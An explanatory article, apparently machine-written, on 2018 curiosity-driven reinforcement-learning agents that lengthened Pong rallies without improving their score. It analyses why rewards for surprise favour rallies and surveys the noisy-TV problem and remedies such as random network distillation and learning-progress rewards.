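# Curiosity-driven agents that prolonged Pong rallies instead of winning

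## What did the curious agents do in Pong?

Curiosity-driven agents are programs that learn by being rewarded for encountering things they failed to predict. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI, the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Edinburgh trained such agents on several dozen video games without rewarding them for the score. One was Pong, the 1970s table-tennis game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. As training went on, the games grew longer, and after a while the score stopped improving.

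The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each time step it receives an observation (in a video game, the picture on the screen), picks an action, and gets back a number, the reward. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. A single reward matters less than the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) trained Pong agents on the score and wrote the return as $r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. One full game is an episode.

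An agent's reward normally comes from outside the agent, and researchers call this extrinsic reward. In Pong, it is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) defines an intrinsic reward as part of the agent's own learning algorithm. The agent computes this reward from its own experience and can then pursue it just as it would pursue a score.

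Researchers want agents that can learn without a score because most tasks, unlike games, don't come with one, and somebody has to invent a reward for each of them. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describe this as a notoriously hard engineering problem. An agent acting at random may never find a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task, while a reward at every step requires a designer to work out in advance what progress looks like. Burda and colleagues also point to babies, who explore without a goal and pick up skills that turn out useful later. Earlier researchers had mostly used curiosity to supplement a score, and nobody had systematically studied what agents do on curiosity alone.

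### The curiosity reward

Let $x_t$ be what the agent sees at time $t$ and $a_t$ the action it takes. (In practice $x_t$ is a stack of the last four observations, in grey and at 84 by 84 pixels, so that the agent can see which way a ball is moving.) A neural network $\phi$ compresses this picture into 512 numbers, its features. A second network, the forward model $f$, takes the current picture and the action and predicts the features of the next picture. Then the game moves on, the next picture arrives, and the reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome:

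$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert_2^2$$

For example, if there were two features instead of 512, and the forward model predicted (3, 5) but the next screen had the features (4, 3), the agent would receive a reward of $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. If the prediction were perfect, the reward would be 0.

The squared error that Burda and colleagues used is a special case of the surprisal, $-\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$, which is larger when the forward model assigned the outcome a lower probability. If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, the surprisal equals the squared error up to a scale factor and a constant.

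The forward model keeps training on the agent's latest experience, so the reward for any one kind of event shrinks as that event becomes familiar. To keep getting reward, the agent has to find transitions the model still predicts poorly. These occur where the agent has spent little time or where the dynamics are complicated.

The choice of features matters a lot because the agent gets no reward for a change that the features leave out. Burda and colleagues tried four kinds. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, did no better than two simpler kinds. "Random features" came from a network that they initialised at random and never trained. "Inverse-dynamics features" came from a network that learns to predict which action led from one screen to the next, and so tends to keep what the agent can control.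 They then tested these two simpler kinds on the full set of Atari games.

### The study

The 54 environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated-robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong, and two 3D mazes, one with a television in it. Burda and colleagues trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm that needs little tuning, and usually ran 128 copies of a game in parallel to collect experience. Most of their curves average three runs with different random seeds. They recorded the game score during training to see how well the agents were playing, but did not use it in the reward.

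They also withheld the end-of-episode signal, which tells a learning agent that a game is over. In some games, that signal provides most of the information that the score would. For example, an agent that gets +1 for every step it stays alive, and is told when it has died, will do well at Breakout without any curiosity. Without the signal, the end of a game is just another transition to the next screen. In Pong, a new game starts with the score at zero after the winning point, and nothing in the training procedure marks the previous game as over.

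*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) has a comparison that helps show whether curiosity did more than keep agents alive. It sets two kinds of curious agent against an agent that got a small constant reward per step and did receive the end-of-episode signal. That agent beat random play in 26 of 47 Atari games, while the curious agents did so in 34 and 36. Its average score relative to humans was still higher than theirs because it did very well in a few games.

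Burda and colleagues reported that agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. A figure caption in their paper gives 71% and 67% "for the majority of the training process". The gap is about two games out of 48. The later tally reverses the order of the two kinds of features, so these results are weak evidence about which was better. Beating a random player is also a low bar. By the later tally, the curious agents reached human level in only five or six games, and in some games, including Ice Hockey and Atlantis, they did worse than random. Still, they scored in most games, even though they had no access to the score and so no obvious reason to score at all.

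### Against the built-in opponent

In one-player Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left, according to Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation. The first side to 21 points wins, a rule from the manual for Atari's *Video Olympics* (1977), the cartridge that contained the game. An agent that never scores therefore ends on −21, and one that never concedes a point ends on +21. Agents trained on the score do very well. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats 20 as the standard result.

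Burda and colleagues report in a single sentence in an appendix that the Pong episodes kept getting longer while the returns levelled off, and they conclude that "the agent maximizes the number of ball bounces, rather than the reward". OpenAI wrote in an October 2018 blog post that even against the game's own opponent, "the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win".

The evidence for that claim about the agent's goal is a pair of curves. How strongly do they support it?

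A game of Pong takes between 21 and 41 points. According to Atari's manual, the computer always serves in the one-player game, so the agent cannot prolong a game by delaying its serve. If games get longer while the final margin stays the same, the rallies must be getting longer.

The flat score is more interesting. Suppose the agent misses any given ball with probability $a$ and the opponent misses with probability $b$, both small. Then the agent wins roughly $b/(a+b)$ of the points, and a rally lasts about $2/(a+b)$ shots. With $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, the agent wins a third of the points and rallies last about 13 shots. If the agent gets better at reaching the ball, so that $a$ falls to 0.05 while $b$ stays the same, rallies lengthen to 20 shots, but the agent now wins half the points and its score goes up. To get longer rallies at the *same* score, $b$ has to fall too. Since the opponent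 is a fixed program that does not improve, the agent must be sending it easier balls.

(This is a sketch. The ball speeds up during a long exchange, so the chance of a miss is not really constant.)

On this reasoning, the combination that Burda and colleagues report favours their reading, provided the score levelled off somewhere in the middle of the range. If it levelled off near −21, the argument fails, because $b$ would be close to zero from the start. The agent would hardly ever score, and as it learned to return more balls, the rallies would lengthen while the score stayed at the bottom. It would have learned to return the ball but not to win points. Returning the ball is quite a natural skill to learn first, because winning a point in Pong takes a particular shot. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) explains that the player has to catch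 the ball on the edge of the paddle to send it off at a sharp angle, since the opponent easily returns a flat ball. An agent acting at random needs about 2,200 steps to see a reward.

Burda and colleagues plot the plateau but don't state its height as a number. Their appendix also plots the *best* return next to the *mean* episode length. The best return can stay flat while typical returns improve, so the two curves may not describe the same games.

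The closest thing to a replication is in *Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a different intrinsic reward and used the 2018 curiosity reward as a baseline. After 80 million steps with no extrinsic reward, the curious agent averaged −8.234 in Pong over its last 50 episodes, roughly equivalent to losing 21–13. An agent at that level has discovered how to score, but it is still far short of the 20 that score-trained agents reach. This makes a plateau in the middle of the range more believable. However, the experiment differed from the 2018 one because Song and colleagues masked the on-screen score and gave every baseline an extra input, a map of what the agent's past actions control. They also published no episode or rally lengths for Pong, so the more striking half of the 2018 observation, the long rallies, still lacks an independent check.

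Even a plateau in mid-range does not show that the agent passed up points it knew how to win. The curiosity reward includes no term for winning, so the agent had no particular reason to learn the winning shot, and it is hard to tell from outside whether it could not win or had no reason to. Showing that it passed up chances would require more evidence, such as a record of the angles at which it hit the ball or a test of how quickly it started winning once it was rewarded for scoring.

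### One agent, both paddles

Burda and colleagues wondered how much of the play they had seen depended on the opponent being a program with a fixed strategy, so they set up two-player Pong with curiosity-driven players on both sides. They call this "multi-agent", but the two players shared the early layers of one network, and OpenAI's post describes a single agent controlling both paddles. In the released code, the file *wrappers.py* gives each paddle six options (do nothing, press the button, or push in one of four directions) and combines them into 36 joint actions. Each joint action lasts four frames. A wrapper called NoReward replaces the game's reward with zero.

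The same agent plays both sides, so it has nothing to gain when either side misses. Because a point for the left is a point against the right, Burda and colleagues call the score meaningless here and plot episode length instead. Episodes grew longer over training, a result they describe as "more and longer rallies over time", with no teacher or opponent to learn from.

After a certain number of steps in one game, the emulator, the software that imitates the old Atari console, began cycling at random through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues attribute a sudden jump in the curve of episode lengths to this limit of the environment, so only the climb before the jump reflects how long the agent could keep a ball in play.

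The colour cycling may have been a feature of the cartridge. A contributor to a forum thread started by scotchegg (2021) recalls that many early Atari games shifted their colours when left idle, to protect television screens from burn-in. In an older thread, opened by Cootster (2005), a hobbyist posted part of the *Video Olympics* program, and its colour routine includes the comment "add attract mode". Attract mode is the usual name for such an idle display, so the cartridge seems to have had the feature. Nobody has shown that it caused the failure in 2018, and it would not obviously explain why the paddles stopped responding.

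Episode length is a cruder measure in two-player Pong than in the one-player game, because the players serve. Under Atari's rules, the side that has just scored serves by pressing the button, and it can wait. When Tampuu and colleagues penalised both of their agents for every lost ball, the agents learned to keep the ball alive by passing it straight across the court. They also learned to put off serving, since a ball out of play could not be lost. Because neither agent chose to serve, the game restarted only through random actions, which took an average of 400 time steps. The Farama Foundation's version of two-player Pong now deducts a point from anyone who holds the ball for more than two seconds. The 2018 wrapper has no such rule, so some of the extra length could in principle have been waiting. It probably wasn't much, because a motionless screen is easy to predict and so gives a curious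 agent almost no reward, and both the paper and OpenAI's post describe long rallies.

Longer rallies alone are not a sign of cooperation either. In the same work by Tampuu and colleagues, agents with the ordinary competitive reward also exchanged more shots as they trained, because both got better at reaching the ball. With training, the cooperative pair's shots came to bounce off the side walls only rarely, while the competitive agents' shots kept bouncing off them about once per hit. Tampuu and colleagues read these figures, and the number of paddle hits per point, from the game's memory. Burda and colleagues released code, raw score data for one of their figures and game-play videos of all 54 environments, but no count of bounces per rally for either version of Pong.

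## Why does a reward for surprise produce long rallies?

Winning a point in Pong and losing one give a curious agent about the same reward. Either way, the ball leaves the screen, a digit in the score changes, and play resumes with a serve like thousands the agent has already seen. The forward model predicts this sequence well, so the agent gets little reward from it. During a rally, the model makes more errors in predicting where the ball and paddles will be next, so the agent gets more reward. On this account, the agent keeps the ball in play because the end of a point, whoever wins it, interrupts the more rewarding rally.

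Burda and colleagues give this explanation for their games in general, but not specifically for Pong. They write that without an end-of-episode signal, death is "to be avoided only if it is boring". It usually is boring, because it returns the agent to the start of the game, where it can predict nearly everything. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the same loss with a player called Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If she fails and the game ends, her real loss is the time it takes to replay an opening she already knows. In Pong, the agent faces a smaller version of this delay after every point.

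In the two-player experiment, one agent moved both paddles, so neither side had anything to gain by beating the other. Against the built-in opponent, the agent controlled only one paddle, but a miss by either side still ended the rally. The best policy for surprise was therefore to return the ball and send it where the opponent could reach it. Games grew longer while the score stayed flat, which seems to mean that the agent was hitting easier balls, and this policy would explain why.

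A point can still be somewhat surprising. OpenAI notes that a curious agent finds a score change rewarding if the screen shows the score and the change is hard to predict. The two-player setup in *wrappers.py* keeps the whole screen, including the scoreboard. But the score only ever goes up by one, just after a ball passes a paddle, so a forward model should learn to predict the change.

### An invented example

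Suppose the agent earns a surprise reward of 1 at each step of a rally and 0.2 at each of the 20 steps after a point. These values are made up, but the discount factor of 0.99 is the 2018 study's setting, according to *See, Hear, Explore* (Dean, Tulsiani and Gupta, 2020). A step lasts four frames, or a fifteenth of a second, so the 20 steps after a point take a little over a second.

If the rally never ends, the return is

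$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

Now suppose that somebody wins the point after every 60 steps of play. Each cycle then has 60 steps at 1 and 20 steps at 0.2, and the return from the start of a rally is

$$\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{59} 0.99^t + 0.2\sum_{t=60}^{79} 0.99^t}{1-0.99^{80}} \approx \frac{45.28+1.99}{0.5525} \approx 85.6.$$

This calculation doesn't depend on who wins the point. An agent that wins every game 21–0 and one that loses every game 0–21 both get 85.6, and both would get more by prolonging the rally.

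However, the forward model keeps learning, so the rally can become less surprising. If surprise in the rally falls to 0.2 per step, the endless and interrupted rallies are both worth 20, and the agent no longer prefers the endless one. More generally, if a step of rally earns $r$ and a step after a point earns $s$, the endless rally is worth about $18(r-s)$ more than the interrupted one. With $r = 0.1$ and $s = 0.2$, the agent would do better to end points, since that is worth 11.8 and rallying forever is worth only 10.

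Burda and colleagues divided the rewards by a running estimate of how much the return varied, to keep them on a steady scale. If $r$ and $s$ both fell tenfold, this rescaling would roughly undo the fall. A rally therefore only has to stay clearly more surprising than a serve, even if neither is very surprising.

Withholding the end-of-episode signal matters because the curiosity reward is a squared error and can never be negative. Suppose the agent did receive the signal, and everything in the game had become equally predictable, with a reward of 0.2 per step. Playing on forever would still be worth a discounted total of 20, while the end of the game would be worth 0, because an agent that receives the signal counts no reward after it. The agent would therefore have a reason to prolong the last point of a game even if a long rally was no more surprising than a short one. Without the signal,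 the end of a game is worth about as much as the end of any other point, and only the difference in surprise can favour a long rally.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also hid the ends of episodes from their Atari agents, because the end of an episode carries information about the task. Burda and colleagues found another benefit in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. Agents with no extrinsic reward explored more of the connected rooms in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* when their returns included rewards from after "game over".

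### What keeps a rally surprising?

The longer the rallies get, the more practice the forward model has at predicting rallies. Why doesn't the surprise run out?

Burda and colleagues did not report how the curiosity reward differed between rallies and serves in Pong, early or late in training, so any answer is conjecture. But *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* lists reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple for the task, or training may fail to find the best version of the model.

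A shortage of examples can make the late part of a long rally surprising. The ball speeds up during a long exchange, creating situations that the agent has rarely reached. As it gets better at returning the ball, it reaches more of them. Burda and colleagues saw something similar in agents with a different curiosity reward, the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. Once these agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggested that they did this because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in an agent's experience. A fast ball late in a rally might attract a curious Pong agent in the same way, at least until it had seen plenty of fast balls.

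Missing information is another plausible explanation. The code in *wrappers.py* shrinks the two-player picture from 210 rows of pixels to 84, so each new row blends two and a half original rows. The angle of a shot depends on where the ball meets the paddle, so a small error in the height of contact could cause a noticeable error in the ball's predicted direction. But the model predicts only one step ahead and then sees the real outcome, so this would mostly produce a burst of surprise at each hit, and longer rallies would produce more bursts.

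An agent can keep earning reward from an error of this kind for a long time. Dean and colleagues rewarded agents for combinations of picture and sound that a network failed to recognise as belonging together. In the game *Alien*, their agent continuously moved back and forth between the two sides of the screen, because each quick crossing produced a slightly delayed sound that was hard for the network to match to the picture.

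Training itself might sustain some surprise. The forward model's training data changes as the agent's play changes, so the model may always lag a little behind. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) reports that a related novelty reward did not vanish in practice, because its model's learning steps never got smaller. This effect would help explain long rallies only if it were stronger during rallies than during serves.

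Randomness would be the most lasting source of surprise, since practice can't remove it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when transitions are noisy, some intrinsic rewards are not guaranteed to shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its environment.

Finally, long rallies could continue after the reward that produced them has faded. If $r$ fell to the level of $s$, the agent would have no reason either to prolong rallies or to stop doing so, and the habit might persist. This cannot fully explain the rallies, because the episodes in 2018 were still getting longer. Rare, fast balls explain that growth more naturally, since the agent reaches new situations each time its play improves. A plot of the curiosity reward through a few late rallies, with the points marked, would resolve much of the uncertainty about the cause.

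### Games in which surprise led to points

The same reward raised the score in other games, and Breakout is the closest comparison. The player bounces a ball off a paddle into a wall of bricks, and each brick it hits disappears and gives points. Burda and colleagues explain that the more bricks the agent hits in a row, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes, which makes what follows harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the full wall returns, which the agent has seen many times. OpenAI reports spikes of curiosity reward when the agent met new brick patterns early in training, and again when it first cleared the level after several hours.

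Breakout and Pong require nearly the same skill, getting the paddle to the ball. An agent that only keeps the ball in play will still score in Breakout, but in Pong it scores only when the opponent misses. The curious agents may have learned much the same behavior in both games, which earned a high score in Breakout and led to long rallies in Pong.

In Bowling, the connection between surprise and score was more accidental. According to OpenAI, the curious agent played better than agents trained directly on the "clipped" score. This comparison somewhat favors curiosity, because clipping usually reduces each reward to little more than its sign, which gives an agent less reason to prefer a big gain to a small one. The researchers think the scoreboard attracted the curious agent because its flashing after a strike is hard to predict. This is a guess from watching the agent, but if it is right,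 the agent could have bowled worse with a different scoreboard.

Burda and colleagues suggest a more general reason why curiosity works in so many games. Game designers tend to guide players by putting new things where they will find them as they progress. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent cannot predict the details of an area it has never visited, so it earns a reward for surprise by advancing. The curious agent discovered 11 levels this way.

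Pong has no later stages to reach, and to win a game the agent has to score 21 points in much the same way. Curiosity gives it little reason to do that. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with their random-network reward alone, the agents got their best scores by interacting with objects, but had no incentive to continue once this became repetitive, and their scores were inconsistent. Dean and colleagues had a similar problem in *Q\*bert*, where a high score requires returning to situations their agent already understood.

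The designers' help also has limits in games much richer than Pong. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) states that curiosity can replace the score entirely in simpler environments such as Atari, but is not enough to finish Game Boy games such as *Pokémon* and *Zelda*. Its agents earned reward for screens unlike any they had seen earlier in the episode. Many learned only one route to one rewarding event, such as entering a new map. Ashok and colleagues used curiosity to find interesting stretches of play, and a language model wrote game guides from them. With these guides, agents completed 22% more tasks in some games, but 30% fewer in the worst case.

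### Long rallies from other rewards

Rewards other than curiosity also produce long rallies. In a 2015 version of their study, Tampuu and colleagues trained two separate Pong agents against each other and varied the reward for scoring, $\rho$. An agent that conceded a point always received a reward of −1. The值 of $\rho$ ranged from +1, the ordinary competitive game, down to −1, where a lost ball penalised both players equally. After 50 rounds of training, each with 250,000 steps, each pair played ten games.

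| Reward for scoring ($\rho$) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 |
| +0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 |
| +0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 |
| +0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 |

The fully cooperative pair exchanged about 655 hits per point, against about 7 for the competitive pair. But the cooperative pair's rallies varied enormously in length, because the agents only sometimes reached a stable pattern in which both paddles stayed at the upper edge of the court and kept the ball going, apparently without end. When they didn't reach it, they eventually missed.

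In the middle of the table, the length of an agent's rallies is a poor guide to its incentives. At $\rho = -0.5$, an agent is penalized for scoring, so its best strategy in principle is to keep the ball in play forever. Yet these agents had slightly shorter rallies than the pair that was trying to win. In the 2017 version, Tampuu and colleagues explain that agents that lack the skill to keep a fast ball in play may do better to compete for the smaller penalty. Wall bounces are a better guide here, since the $\rho = -0.5$ pair hit far fewer angled shots, but that measure does not change smoothly across the table either.

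Christiano and colleagues got long rallies by accident. Their agents learned from a reward predictor, a network trained on comparisons between pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. In this experiment, a program made the comparisons by using the true score to pick the clip in which the agent did better. Normally the researchers kept adding comparisons as the agent improved, and with 3,300 of these comparisons their Pong agents came close to or matched agents trained on the real score. When they used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to volleys that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

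Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a predictor that had captured only part of the true reward. This probably happened in Pong because a beginner almost never hits the ball, so the early clips would contain many lost points and few won ones. The predictor would then learn that losing points is bad before it learned much about scoring.

Someone who saw only a long rally could not tell whether the agent was rewarded for surprise, penalized for any lost ball, or penalized only for its own misses. The agent might also be trying to win against an equally good opponent. The rally is better evidence against some rewards than for any particular one. A well-trained agent rewarded with the ordinary score should easily beat the built-in opponent, so an agent that has long rallies with that opponent and keeps losing points probably had a different reward or learned badly.

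Other details of play narrow the possible explanations. The cooperative agents delayed serving, whereas a curious agent should serve promptly. The flat, identical shots in the best cooperative rallies should also quickly stop surprising a curious agent. If the 2018 agents also settled into one repeating shot, it would be hard to argue that surprise was still keeping the rally going.

A more direct test would change what follows a point. Suppose a researcher showed a new, unpredictable picture for the 20 steps after each point, raising the surprise there from 0.2 to 2 per step. In the invented example, ending points would then be worth about 118, compared with 100 for the endless rally. A curious agent should start ending rallies early, by missing the ball if necessary, while an agent penalized for lost balls would have no reason to change its play.

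## Is the long rally an instance of the noisy-TV problem?

An agent that earns reward for prediction errors can get stuck watching television static, because it can never learn to predict the next pattern of dots and so keeps earning reward. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and the name covers any source of randomness that holds an agent's attention in this way. A curious Pong agent in a long rally looks fairly similar, since it also stays with something surprising and neglects the score. Whether it has the same problem depends on whether practice could make the rally predictable.

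The noisy-TV problem was known before it had that name. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning system for its predictor's errors. This assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its errors were large, as he later acknowledged in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005). *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) had already pointed out the flaw: in a partly random world, the system will focus on whatever is "inherently unpredictable". The 1991 system therefore earned reward for expected improvements in its predictions. In a test world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others were not, its error on the non-random reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. The name came later, but *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective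 Attention* (2007) already describes an agent sitting in front of a screen full of white noise.

### Why a perfect model doesn't help

Suppose the forward model is perfect, so that it knows the exact probability $p_i$ of every possible next screen. Outcome $i$ has a surprisal of $-\log p_i$ and occurs with probability $p_i$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

This is the entropy of the transition, a standard measure of its randomness. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, a coin flip has $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and a television that jumps to one of 30 equally likely channels has $\log 30 \approx 3.4$. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy, even when it has nothing left to learn about them.

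The squared error in the 2018 curiosity reward causes the same problem, with variance in place of entropy. If the features encode a coin flip as 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every flip.

A more expressive forward model doesn't solve the noisy-TV problem. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that can represent several possible futures instead of averaging them, and reports that it explored better than several earlier methods. But the reward is an upper bound on the surprisal, so even with a perfect model the agent would still be rewarded for random outcomes.

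### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment literally in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained with only this reward never found the goal, so they got no reward to learn from. When the researchers added the curiosity reward, the agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

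The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically whether the agent used random or inverse-dynamics features. Some runs still learned to reach the goal consistently if trained long enough.

Inverse-dynamics features tend to keep only what the agent can control, which can help it ignore a noisy TV. Here, though, the agent controls the remote, and a change of channel reveals which action it took, so the features are likely to keep the picture on the television. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, note that these features can cope with noise the agent only observes, but fail when the agent causes the noise.

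The same trap appeared in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the randomness came from "sticky actions" instead of a television. Burda and colleagues used this setting in their work on random network distillation. The game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which is a standard way to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. An agent rewarded for forward-model error as well as score ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so its prediction error stayed high. Its final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent rewarded for score alone. Similar behavior appeared in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

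### Which kind of surprise does a rally offer?

OpenAI treats novelty as a useful source of prediction error. It attributes the noisy-TV problem to two other sources: randomness, and missing information or a model too weak for the task.

Novelty is a fairly good explanation for the long Pong rallies, because they produce fast balls that the agent has rarely seen. If it is the whole explanation, the attraction should eventually fade as practice makes fast balls familiar.

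Randomness is a poor explanation for the long rallies. The built-in opponent is a fixed program, and Burda and colleagues describe repeating each action for exactly four frames in their Atari games, which adds no randomness. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, but the forward model receives the chosen action as an input, so this randomness doesn't add to the model's prediction error. Pathak and colleagues mention some randomness in where Atari games place the player after a reset. In Pong, this would make the start of a game more surprising, which if anything would make a long rally less attractive by comparison.

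Missing information is harder to rule out, since the shrunken picture may hide the angle of a shot. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, show that a partial view alone can trap a curious agent. Their agent had to cross a chain of rooms while seeing only a small area in front of it. Each turn revealed things that were not in the previous picture, so the forward model could not predict them however long it trained. The agent kept earning reward for turning, and turned more and moved forward less than an agent with a better reward. With six rooms, curiosity had essentially no advantage left over having no intrinsic reward.

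Pong shows the whole court on the screen, so much less information is hidden from the model. But a task can be too hard to predict even when nothing is hidden. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys don't move at random, but predicting the position of each one is so difficult that the robot might never move on to another object. A ball bouncing off a paddle should be much easier to predict, though the 2018 forward model's remaining error is unknown.

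### Two readings, and how to decide between them

Burda and colleagues write that they "did not observe this effect" in their experiments on games, which is why they built the maze. They also warn that a poor learning algorithm, a weak model or a partial view can cause "exactly the same problem" in a world that isn't random.

The Pong agent may have been exploring as intended. On this reading, the forward model was still learning from longer and faster rallies, so the agent was right to continue them. Burda and colleagues seem to take this view, since they list "rally-making" in two-player Pong among the useful behaviors their agents learned.

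The other reading is that paddle hits acted as a noisy TV, and each one kept earning the agent a little reward because its model never fully learned to predict the angle of a shot. This would be easy to miss because an agent that keeps hitting the ball looks like it is playing well, while one stuck in front of a television is obviously doing nothing useful. The growth of the rallies doesn't show which reading is right, since an agent attracted by unpredictable hits would also have longer rallies as its skill improved.

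A researcher could find out by stopping the agent's training, letting it play many more games, and continuing to train only the forward model on them. If the surprise came from novelty, the error during rallies should fall towards the error after a point is scored. If it levels off clearly higher, there is something the model cannot learn. The researcher could then try a larger network and the full-size picture, and if the error falls further, the cause was a weak model or missing information. Randomness is easy to test separately by saving the game just before a hit, repeating the same action from that position many times, and checking whether the next picture ever differs.

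Plotting the reward from the original training run would be less informative, since the agent and the forward model were both changing.

### Rewards that ignore noise

Random network distillation (RND) trains a predictor network to match the output of a target network instead of predicting the future. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each new screen the agent reaches into a list of numbers. The predictor receives the same screen and outputs its own list, and the reward is the squared error between the two. The predictor trains on the screens the agent visits, so familiar screens come to earn little. The correct list depends only on the current screen, so no randomness affects it. The two networks have the same architecture, so the predictor can in principle produce the correct list.

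In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, about twenty times the score of the agent rewarded for forward-model error. Moving between two rooms gave the RND agent little intrinsic reward because both were familiar.

OpenAI says that these choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". I think this is too strong, because real static produces a new picture every time, and RND rewards new pictures. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested something close to this in a grid of 900 cells. In half the grid, each cell always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, the pattern was random on every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured how badly each agent's model predicted the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

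| Reward for exploring | Final prediction error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement in prediction | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |

Given pixels, RND did almost as badly as plain prediction error. It did well only when it received the agent's position, which contains no noise.

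Pathak and colleagues instead reward the agent for disagreement among five forward models, measured as the variance of their predictions. The models start from different random weights and learn from different random samples of the agent's experience. In an unfamiliar situation their predictions differ, so the reward is high. For a coin flip, all five models eventually predict 0.5, so the reward falls to 0 even though every prediction is still wrong by 0.5.

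Curiosity-Critic, the winning method in the table, rewards the agent for the current prediction error minus an estimate of the part that more training would not remove. A second network, the critic, makes this estimate by learning how large the error on each transition still is after the forward model has trained on it. In the random half of the grid, the best guess is 0.5 for each pixel, which leaves an error of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} \approx 7.07$. Once the critic has learned this number, the agent gets roughly no reward for static. The critic came within 5% of it after only 400 steps, since it is easier to learn the size of an error than to learn to make the prediction itself.

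Bhaskara and Wang point out that in practice the critic also subtracts error that the forward model is too limited to reduce. That matters for Pong, where a weak model is a more plausible cause than randomness. However, their only experiments so far are in this small grid. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) goes further by penalising unlearnable variation, except where the agent's near future offers enough to learn.

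### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's 1991 solution was to reward learning progress, the rate at which predictions improve. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) explains that pure noise then earns no reward, because observing it doesn't improve the model's predictions. This improvement is hard to measure. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, a simple version that compared the error just before and after each training step did worse than random movement, partly because a single observation gives such a noisy estimate.

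Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, address this with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of its mean squared error. A separate error model $g$ looks at the current observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ and estimates the log error that the *previous* version of the dynamics model would have made on average. The reward is the difference:

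$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t.$$

If the error falls from 4 to 2, the reward is $\log 4 - \log 2 \approx 0.69$. If it stays at 4, the reward is 0. With static, individual errors vary, but the reward averages about zero.

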